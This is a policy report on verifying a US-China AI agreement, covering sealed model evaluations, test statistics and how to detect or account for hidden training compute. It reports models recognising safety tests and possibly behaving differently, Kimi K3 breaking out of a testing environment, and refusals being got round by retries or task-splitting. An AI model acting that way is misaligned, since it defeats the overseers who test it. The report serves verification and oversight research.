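1. Both sides read and approve the test program.
2. The developer loads the model in encrypted form, and the tester loads the questions in encrypted form.
3. The hardware signs a statement of which program it is running and the fingerprint of the model.
4. The program runs the tests and releases only the agreed output, such as "3 failures in 300 requests".

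Releasing only a score also addresses the worry about copying, since a rival can learn much more from thousands of full answers than from one number. According to MIRI, requiring the same weights during evaluation and deployment could catch a developer that tested a weaker model than the one it deployed. MIRI also warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Some groundwork is under way through a research agreement, announced by NIST, between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it.

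Even with perfect hardware, a sealed test would probe less thoroughly than a human tester, who can follow up on anything odd. The test program can only run checks that both sides thought of and approved in advance.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running open weights | What the released model can do, with the outsider's own effort | What the developer tested, and what others will do to the model |
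| Public interface | What a customer can obtain from the service | Which model answered, and its abilities without filters |
| Pre-release access | Results and effort, before launch | Whether the developer releases the same model |
| Embedded evaluators | All five parts, if the company shows them everything | Whether the other government believes them |
| Fingerprint | Whether two files are identical | Whether anyone tested them well |
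| Secure environment | The results of agreed tests on an identified model | What a more inventive tester would have found |

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 requests for help with a dangerous task, and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)^n

If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If it fails more often, the chance is lower. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n clean tests, the upper bound at this confidence level is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

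Whether 1% is good enough depends on how many people ask. If a service received 100,000 such requests a month, it could answer 1,000 of them. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the task a few times.

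Independence is also hard to achieve. If the 300 requests were ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the model treated all rewordings of a question alike, the tester would have run only 30 independent tests, and the bound would be about 10%. The bound would also apply only to the kinds of request in the sample. A model that refuses 300 direct questions about a virus may help with the same work when someone splits it into innocent-looking steps, as GLM-5.2 did with software exploits.

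The formula also holds only if the developer reports every series it runs. If the true failure rate is 1% and the developer runs 20 separate series of 300 tests, it has about a 63% chance of getting at least one series with no failures. It could publish that series alone without stating anything false. Using a fingerprint to commit to a test plan in advance would make this much harder, provided that outsiders could also tell how many plans the developer had committed to.

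Small samples also limit tests of dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 completed the full simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. That is enough to refute a claim that the model can't do it, but the usual 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the result shows the model can complete the attack under test conditions, but not how reliably it could attack real corporate networks.

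### Why a good result can still mislead

Low scores on dangerous tasks are the hardest to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to bring it out. UK AISI acknowledges that its setup probably slightly understated what the open models could do, because it made no special effort to optimise their performance. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Z.ai wanted CAISI to bring out the model's ability, but a developer hiding a dangerous ability wouldn't volunteer the best prompt.

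Models that recognise tests are a more awkward problem. Researchers reported this ability in leading American models in 2025. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a study of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai by Neo Research, a Singapore-based laboratory. Neo Research placed each model in fictional scenarios that threatened its goals or its continued operation. Within a few months, the Chinese models went from almost never recognising such tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for recognition. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

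If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use, because it may be behaving differently for the test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of 300 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 60 tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. If it passes all of those too, the tester can conclude only that its failure rate in real use is below about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 unrecognised tests would support. The tester also doesn't know which 60 these are, or whether the model recognised all 300. More realistic tests would help, and so would reading the model's reasoning. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model that writes its reasoning out, but American developers often show outsiders only a summary.

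A good result for a released model also provides no evidence about models the developer keeps to itself. A company could use an unreleased system for research or give it to a government, and outsiders could not find it through a public interface or download. Only embedded evaluators could routinely find such a model, and only if the company let them look. Retesting therefore gives each government a delayed view of the other's abilities, and the delay may grow as developers hold back their strongest systems.

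Finally, a score can depend on the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR gave three different values for the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs, and it didn't regard the figures as robust. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. Small differences can also matter. On the same test of exploit development, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, while its joint assessment with UK AISI gave 24%, so the model would have met a treaty ceiling of 23% in the first report but breached it in the second. A treaty would need to fix the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the margin of error along with the threshold.

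### What exchanging testing practices would add

The exchange of best practices that Bessent expects could settle many of these details. If both governments knew how the other's institutes prompt a model, how many attempts they allow and how they count partial success, each could interpret the other's reports correctly. Other countries already have a forum for this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice, according to UK AISI. China was not among the network's founding members.

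The two governments could learn more by practising on the same model. Each could download one open-weight model, confirm that the fingerprints match and run an agreed set of tests. Because the model is identical, any difference in the scores would come from the testers' methods. No developer would have to reveal anything it hadn't already published, and neither government would need access to the other's laboratories. If the two governments' institutes couldn't agree on the results for a model they both had, they would have little reason to trust each other's scores for models that only one of them could see.

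They could also share ways to contain a model during tests. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI testing environment, so an agreement that led to more testing could cause accidents if the tests were run carelessly.

Exchanging practices would not show that a developer had followed them or applied them to the model it released. Sharing too much carries some risk, because a detailed method for bringing out a model's ability to design weapons would also help people who want to use that ability. The governments could reasonably exchange their scoring rules and general methods while keeping the most dangerous questions secret.

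## What can each country see from outside?

A government can't test a model it doesn't know exists. To find a secret training programme without the other side's permission, it has to look for the building, electricity, chips, money and staff that such a programme needs.

### How big a target is 10,000 chips?

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with their servers and network equipment. That total is 1.5 kW per chip, so a 10,000-chip cluster would draw about 15 MW before cooling. This is about 1.6% of the capacity of the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated at about 946 MW in September 2026.

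Nobody could plausibly hide another Colossus 2. But 10,000 H100s fit in about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, and could complete the 100-day training run described in the first section.

The electricity needed for a given amount of computing is also falling. On its *Google Omaha* page, updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the Nebraska site runs 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 1.2 kW each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW each. At those ratios, a 10 MW building would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and about 23,000 in 2028. Because satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, any detection limit expressed in chips will soon be out of date.

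### Satellite and infrared images

To identify AI data centres from above, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Its analysts usually start with published reports and use AI tools to look for an address in documents such as building permits. They then compare images taken over months or years to see when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished the work. Free, low-resolution images are good enough for the early stages.

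Images can also show whether a building is running. At a site in Chester, Virginia, operated by the cloud company CoreWeave, coloured streaks in an image showed that the cooling fans were turning, which Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* page treats as evidence that the second building is in use. Images can contradict company announcements too, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found in case studies of the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's first Colossus site.

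Large sites take months or years to build, so even occasional images can reveal them long before they are finished. Refitting an existing warehouse leaves much less to photograph. Scher and Thiergart also think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones, and may not reliably distinguish either from other industrial buildings. Drones and aircraft would get sharper pictures from better angles, but the other country can close its airspace to them.

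Infrared cameras measure heat. AI chips run day and night, so a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range while other buildings warm up and cool down. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, advertises them as a way to detect the day a data centre starts operating. Even if this works, the warning would come much later than one from a construction photograph, because the chips would already be installed.

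### Where the 10,000-chip figure comes from

The claim that satellites can reliably find a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one piece of open research. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a classifier that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in his sample with a power capacity above 10 MW. The four it missed had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten convert 10 MW into 10,000 chips by assuming 1 kW per chip. Teague and colleagues' figure of 1.5 kW would give about 6,700.

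The four sites the classifier missed were the only ones below 10 MW in the sample, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW. The classifier could therefore start to fail anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is only a convenient round number.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a physical reason to expect a limit of roughly this size: the cooling equipment stops looking unusual.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
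|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very, on a small building: only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

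These comparisons use American buildings, and Chinese ones may differ. The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think searchers could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect facilities near the top of that range to be hard to conceal.

The error could also go the other way. One study can show that detection is possible at a given size, but it can't establish the smallest size anyone could detect. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than the public and can combine images with other evidence.

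A search also needs a low rate of false alarms. Suppose analysts scan a million buildings with a program that wrongly flags one in a thousand. They would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to find one real site. Satellite images therefore work best as a first filter, with another source to narrow down the list.

### Electricity

Data centres draw a high and nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night. With accurate measurements, an analyst could estimate how much computing a site was doing, although Wasil and colleagues caution that such estimates may only be good enough to catch large violations.

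A 10 MW facility stands out in an electricity company's records, but that much demand doesn't mean it is an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds exceed that size worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

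A foreign government could detect a new load within days if it could get electricity meter readings. But an operator can avoid the grid by generating its own power. This is suspicious only where it is rare, and it may become normal in the United States as data-centre companies are encouraged to bring their own generators.

Published national electricity totals are far too coarse to reveal a hidden cluster. According to Blockport, citing the China Electricity Council, Chinese data centres used 22.9 billion kilowatt-hours in the first quarter of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier. That is an average of about 10.6 GW. A hidden 15 MW cluster would add 0.14%, which is too little to detect when consumption is growing that fast.

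### Sales records and published documents

Someone has to buy the chips before using them, so sales records can give the earliest warning. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching for a region importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres need, and having banks flag unusually large purchases. The US State Department already does something similar for arms exports through its Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check buyers before a sale and after delivery. But shell companies can disguise a purchase, and chips made inside the country never pass through customs.

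Sales records are also much better at showing who owns chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to a company but identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. It could attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for. That would limit any hidden cluster to about a million chips, which is still a hundred times larger than a cluster of 10,000.

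In the year before an agreement took effect, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, according to an AI Futures Project estimate quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. This 80% confidence interval assumes that Washington competently carries out the group's recommended policies. At today's chip numbers, the range would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The group says it is still quite uncertain about its model of covert projects.

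Company filings, building permits and local news reveal some of the locations. They are easy to search and often appear before construction starts, but they mostly concern projects that nobody is hiding. Epoch, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, said that some American sites are so obscure that no news story or database mentions them. It also said that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing. The 15 MW cluster is well below that size.

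Job advertisements can help for similar reasons. An advertisement for engineers to run large training clusters in a city with no known data centre would be a good lead. A secret programme can recruit privately, but an absence of publications can also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he concluded that their scientists were working on a bomb. Missing publications may take months to notice, and they suggest that a programme exists without showing where it is.

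### Intercepts and spies

A country could intercept a data centre's external network traffic to learn what it is computing, but it would miss the traffic characteristic of training. During training, thousands of chips keep exchanging updates to the model, and these exchanges stay inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the external traffic as modest and intermittent, and an operator can eliminate it by disconnecting the training network.

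Messages between people are probably a better target. An email about a secret project's budget could reveal what the project is for, which no photograph would. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence, meaning human sources, hacking and intercepts, among six approaches that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. They treat satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements.

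Nobody can say how quickly an intelligence agency would detect a violation. It might learn of one before construction begins if it has a source in the right ministry, and otherwise might never find out. Even an agency that knows of a violation may be unable to use the evidence, because publishing it could expose the source. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find this kind of evidence harder to verify. A government could therefore know that its rival was cheating and still fail to convince its allies.

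*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will matter more because AI will make technical collection cheap and flood it with noise and disinformation. But AI could also make human sources harder to run, since counterintelligence services might use it to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents.

Sensors near a suspected site could pick up vibrations from its pumps and fans, even if the site is underground. Because the sensors have to be close, they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country. The operator can also dampen the vibrations.

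### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower may know what a data centre is for, which model it is training and whether managers have lied to inspectors. Wasil and colleagues count contractors and local residents, as well as employees, as potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness is unclear because it depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

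A violation is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. Suppose each insider has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation in a given year. With 200 insiders, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. With 20 insiders, it is about 10%. The real chances are probably lower, since a government choosing staff for a secret project would pick the people least likely to talk.

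However, a large training run is hard to operate with almost no staff. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to figures cited by Teague and colleagues. Many network faults require someone to unplug a part, clean it and put it back. A hidden cluster could rely on spare equipment instead of repairs, but it would need more chips and the training would take longer.

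Rewards can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that Merrill Lynch had misused its customers' money received $83 million in total after a $415 million settlement.

A reporting line for insiders is much harder to arrange across a border. A Chinese engineer who told Washington about a secret data centre could be prosecuted for espionage, as could an American who told Beijing. The state might also monitor employees or cut them off from outsiders. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but those require access. Without it, a reporting line probably works best when the insider can contact a domestic regulator or newspaper. The other government would then learn about the violation from the public record, which could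 take anywhere from days to years.

### Why finding the building isn't enough

Observers could tell what the Krasnoyarsk radar was for from its location and the direction it faced. They can learn much less about a data centre's purpose from its exterior, because training a forbidden model and answering customers' questions can use the same chips in the same building, draw similar amounts of power and give off similar amounts of heat.

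Outside observers may not even know who is using a data centre. Epoch's page on the Omaha site lists the owner and four types of chip, but marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. The most dangerous place for a violation may therefore be a well-known commercial data centre, where an operator could start a forbidden run without building or buying anything.

Spreading chips across several sites also makes training harder to observe from outside. Training used to require very fast connections between all the chips, which kept them in one place. Clark (2025) describes a Google DeepMind method, Streaming DiLoCo, that trains models with billions of parameters across separate sites to similar quality, using roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. Those models were far smaller than frontier ones, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a large training run that violated an agreement.

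If it did work, ten sites with 1,000 chips each could replace one with 10,000. Suppose outsiders have a 90% chance of finding the single large site but only a 5% chance of finding each small one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 40%. Finding one site could also lead investigators to the others through shared suppliers or staff.

Cameras can't see a finished underground site, but they can see the digging, and the site still has to release its heat somewhere. Teague and colleagues also studied data centres on the seabed. They judged that infrared cameras would be unlikely to detect one except in shallow, calm water. Its construction would be easier to notice, because it would require large pressure vessels from a few known shipyards and one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, most of which broadcast their positions. They consider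 this a less likely way to cheat than an underground site or a data centre disguised as another kind of industrial plant.

In all these cases, a cluster is easiest to detect during construction. A government might have finished building a hidden cluster before an agreement began, so both sides would benefit from archived images and sales records from the preceding years.

### Which country is easier to see?

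Beijing can learn a great deal about American data centres from public sources. Listed companies tell investors how much they are spending, and local authorities publish permits. Epoch's public catalogue combines these records with satellite images. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission on China that Beijing also buys compiled data from vendors, extends its sensor coverage through its position in markets such as drones and autonomous vehicles, and intercepts data in transit. A 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that attackers could steal or spy on models in leading American data centres. If so, Beijing may sometimes be able to learn what a data centre is computing as well as where it is.

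Washington has less public information to work with. China announces many of its large projects, including ten national data-centre hubs that Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the private intelligence firm Strider and the American policy group SCSP, maps AI data centres across the country. But a secret site would not appear among announced projects. The global count of data centres above 10 MW is probably too low, partly because it misses Chinese ones. China also widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover more documents and data related to national security, which makes it risky for people there to help foreign researchers.

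Satellites make up for some of this. Tearline's *Tracking the Industrial Growth of Modern China with High-Resolution Panchromatic Imagery* used them because other data on industrial development can be hard to obtain. American intelligence agencies may know far more than the public, but IFP, an American think tank, evidently doesn't think they know enough. It recommends that they prioritize finding out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing capacity and how those competitors use it. IFP expects that the agencies would probably have to do much of the checking if the two countries made a deal before better verification technology was ready.

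The United States has so many large data centres that a forbidden run could easily take place in one Beijing already knows about, so more satellite images would add little. A forbidden run could also take place at a known Chinese site, but Washington has to worry more than Beijing does about sites it hasn't found.

China could narrow that gap without letting anyone in by giving the United States a list of its data centres above 10 MW. American analysts could use satellite images to check that the listed sites exist and roughly match their stated size, and could concentrate on large buildings that aren't on the list. Finding even one unlisted data centre would then give the United States a reason to ask for an explanation, which it doesn't have today because there is no list.

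## What would a limit on training compute require?

A list of data centres shows where a country keeps its chips. To rely on a limit on training compute, each government would also need to know what the other's chips had been doing. The promise might read, "Neither country will let any developer train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP." It combines three claims:

- The country has declared all its large clusters of AI chips.
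- No declared cluster has carried out a run above the limit.
- No developer has split a run, or labelled it as something else, to stay under the limit.

The agreement has to say what counts towards a model's training compute. Otherwise a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, call it finished, and use its weights as the starting point for a "new" model with another 9 × 10^25. The count therefore has to include all the training that went into a model's weights. The two sides must also decide whether experiments count. Epoch AI counts only the final run, and by that measure OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but it probably used more if experiments are included.

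Nobody can determine how much compute was used to train a model by examining the finished model. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the figure "speculative" and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Anthropic had passed a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and better evidence has to come from the chips used to train the model.

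### From a list of chips to a count of operations

Scher and Thiergart propose finding the chips, excluding those that couldn't support a large run, and then establishing that the rest were doing something else. They rated the methods in November 2024:

| Step | Method | Feasibility | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Owners register their chips and locations | High | Under 1 year |
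| Declare | Inspectors count chips and check their identities | High | Under 1 year |
| Exclude | Limit the data that can pass between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Exclude | Build chips that can run models but not train them | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Account | Operators log training in enough detail to repeat it | High | Under 1 year |
| Account | A trusted data centre re-runs parts of the logged work | Medium | 1–5 years |
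| Account | Operators add up verified use and compare it with capacity | Medium | Under 1 year |

The baseline declaration would list AI chips by type, serial number, owner and location. It would have to cover cloud companies and many other businesses, because most AI compute is probably outside the frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI. It would also need a common unit for counting different chips. A Huawei Ascend 910C counts as about 0.6 of an H100, based on the peak speeds listed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

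Such a list may be less sensitive than it sounds. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Chips that reached China in breach of US export controls would be harder to account for, because their owners would hesitate to declare them if Washington could use the list to trace the smugglers. The first declaration might therefore need an amnesty. Developers can also rent chips in other countries, so a bilateral agreement would need reports from cloud companies there.

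Each side can then check the declaration against production and sales. The chips a country holds should equal those it made or imported, minus those it exported or scrapped. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers of the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, so memory sales offer a second check on chip production. Public estimates can also help. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) supplements earlier counts of chip sales and owners with the computing capacity of five leading developers.

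Scrapped chips are a weak point in the count. If a country with a million chips reported that 3% had failed in a year, its rival would have to accept that 30,000 chips were dead or ask to see them. Secret production would also make the count wrong. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for hidden ones once, when the agreement begins.

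Excluding some hardware from the checks keeps the work manageable. Scher and Thiergart would leave out most ordinary processors and gaming cards, and perhaps sites with very few AI chips. Chips sold for inference are harder to exclude because engineers can adapt some of them for training. A more promising method is to restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run models for users, but it couldn't exchange updates with other groups fast enough for a large training run. Better methods of training over slow connections could eventually make this restriction ineffective.

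For the remaining chips, operators have to explain how they used them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could apply to each customer:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

Providers would report compute totals twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors, with billing records as support. Reporting every six months would be too slow for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because 20,000 H100s could reach it in under five months at 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of their peak speed.

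An operator could also report a false utilisation figure. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but half as much at 20%. An auditor would do better to count chip-hours, which are harder to fake, and assume the highest plausible utilisation. To catch a developer that splits a run between several customer accounts, the auditor would also need to know who controls each account.

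Even when logs are honest, chips may perform more operations than the declared total, because they often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a declared run of 10^25. A cheat could attribute the extra operations to repetition and use them for something else. Re-running samples of the work would expose some false logs. Sensors might expose others, as Kimpson (2026) found in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* when testing whether the current a chip drew matched its declared work.

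### How much can go unexplained?

At 40% utilisation, a country's declared stock of a million H100-equivalent chips would perform 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three days. Over two years, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. To rule out a 10^26 run spread over that period, operators would have to account for all but 0.4% of the work. About 4,000 chips running continuously could do that remaining 0.4%. In the example of repeated calculations, a third of the chips' work was missing from the declared total.

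The 0.4% figure is a worst case, because a developer couldn't easily combine spare hours on thousands of unrelated chips into one run. But it explains why Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in limiting connections. If a group of chips can't take part in a large run, nobody needs an exact account of what those chips did.

Counting the chips themselves is easier. If 0.4% of the listed chips had gone missing, inspectors would need to check about 750 at random to have a 95% chance of noticing. They wouldn't find chips that had never been on the list.

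A cheater could also combine several routes, such as unexplained time at declared sites and a small hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer for this, such as checking each route against half the limit.

### What a hidden cluster could train

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, would deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second at 40% utilisation. It would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and about four years to reach 5 × 10^26, the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run. That estimate relies on statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models may have used more.

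Using lower-precision numbers or linking several hidden clusters would shorten these times. The speed above is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers. For linked clusters, Scher and Thiergart consider a case in which using 20 sites of 5,000 chips carries a 30% penalty compared with a single site. The table uses the same penalty for three sites.

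| Hidden chips | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 10,000, 16-bit | 290 days | 4 years |
| One cluster of 10,000, 8-bit | 145 days | 2 years |
| Three clusters, 16-bit, no loss | 96 days | 16 months |
| Three clusters, 16-bit, 30% penalty | 125 days | 21 months |
| Three clusters, 8-bit, 30% penalty | 63 days | 10 months |

The 8-bit rows somewhat overstate what a cheater could do, because some steps in training need more precise numbers. An agreement would still have to specify how to count 8-bit operations, and anyone estimating compute from chip-hours would have to allow for their faster rate.

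A four-year run would make little sense today because a developer that started later with better chips, better methods and more money would overtake it. Rahman uses a model of this effect to estimate that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months under current growth rates. If a treaty slowed progress in chips and methods, that figure could rise to about two years, which would give a cheater more time. In two years, the single hidden cluster could easily pass 10^26, and with 8-bit arithmetic it could just about match Grok 4's training compute.

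Splitting the training run between sites doesn't necessarily make the cheat safer. Suppose the other side has a 5% chance each month of finding any one cluster, whatever it has found elsewhere. One 16-bit cluster running for 290 days has a 39% chance of discovery. Three clusters running for 96 days have the same chance, because the number of cluster-months is the same. With the 30% penalty, the chance rises to 47%. Splitting does leave the other side much less time to respond, but three clusters require the cheat to divert 30,000 chips instead of 10,000. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic is more useful to a cheat because it halves the running time without extra chips, which cuts the single cluster's risk to about 22%.

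### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. That estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which gave a range from a halving every 14 months to one every 5 months, or roughly 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year. Rahman assumes a 1.5-fold fall each year under a treaty that restricted research. At the start, the 10,000 hidden H100s would take 290 days to train a model that needs 10^26 FLOP. The next table shows how long they would take to match that model as the compute needed falls.

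| Yearly improvement in methods | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 193 days | 129 days | 86 days |
| 1.8 times | 161 days | 89 days | 50 days |
| 3 times | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 5.3 times | 55 days | 10 days | 2 days |

Developers that obey the limit also benefit from more efficient training. If efficiency triples each year, a permitted run of 10^26 operations would in two years achieve what takes nine times as much compute today. A limit on training compute therefore slows the growth of capability but doesn't cap it.

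A growing share of a model's ability also comes from outside the main training run. Developers improve reasoning and coding through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. A limit could count this training too, and the draft treaty by Scher and others does so by setting a separate, lower cap on training after the main run.

Newer reasoning models rely more heavily on computing during use, which is harder to count than computing during training. A developer at the training limit could let its model reason for longer on each query without breaching the limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the major cloud services already record how much text each query takes in and produces, in some cases including the model's reasoning, and that regulators could require such records fairly soon. These records would be self-reported, and customer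 records might not include a developer's internal use.

Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", which passes on some of the teacher's ability using much less compute. If the teacher took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the student 2 × 10^25, neither exceeds the limit, but their combined 1.1 × 10^26 does. The agreement could count the teacher's compute towards the student's total. Inspectors would then have to know where the training data came from, and a developer that had secretly copied a foreign model through its public interface would have a strong reason to hide this.

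Finally, developers can spread training over many small sites. Rahman's simulations suggest that they could exceed all existing and proposed limits this way without using any cluster large enough to require registration, though training would be considerably less efficient. The results at the largest scales are uncertain, because the largest published run of this kind used only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The inefficiency also helps monitors, because a developer evading the limit would need more chips in total, so more would be missing from a registry. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed and combining registries with inspections and whistleblower programmes.

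### Could the governments keep lowering the limit?

The usual reply to these problems is that the limit can be changed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it. When a developer matched an earlier model's performance with less compute, the panel would lower the limit, leaving a safety margin because tests are imprecise. The European Union's AI Act offers a precedent, since it lets the European Commission update the Act's compute threshold without going back to the full Parliament.

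At threefold annual progress, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^25 after two years to cover the same capability. The number of chips that could go unexplained would fall from 4,000 to about 440. Inspectors would have to check more companies and look for much smaller hidden sites. Under the lowest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, 40 chips could complete a forbidden run in two years.

Lowering the limit also depends on evidence that developers may prefer to keep secret. A company that discovered a way to train models with much less compute would know that disclosing it could reduce what it was allowed to do. If the United States and China both had to approve each change to the limit, the country with the better methods might refuse to lower it.

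A more modest defence of the limit is that it only has to delay a violator. A government with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 run in 29 days. If the checks left it with 1,000 hidden chips, the run would take almost eight years, which meets Scher and Thiergart's aim of making a violation take 100 times as long. But after two years of threefold annual progress in training efficiency, a new run on the same 1,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 11 months.

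That delay could still be valuable if governments used it. Baker and colleagues don't think any fixed amount of compute can remain out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could extend the delay by restricting chip production or large experiments on training methods, but they would then have more to verify. The temptation to cheat would probably grow over time. If frontier developers would otherwise have increased their compute fivefold a year, after two years a limit would hold them to a twenty-fifth of what they wanted to use.

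### Would notice of large runs be enough?

A duty to give notice is less demanding than a limit. Before starting a run above a threshold, a developer would report the date, the site, the number and type of chips, and the planned number of operations, and could then train the model. The US order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but at only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Governments could likewise set lower thresholds for the runs that worry them most.

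The number of notices would be manageable at first. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That is roughly one new model a week from 2027 to 2029. The projection covers only notable models that developers announce, so the number of runs would be higher.

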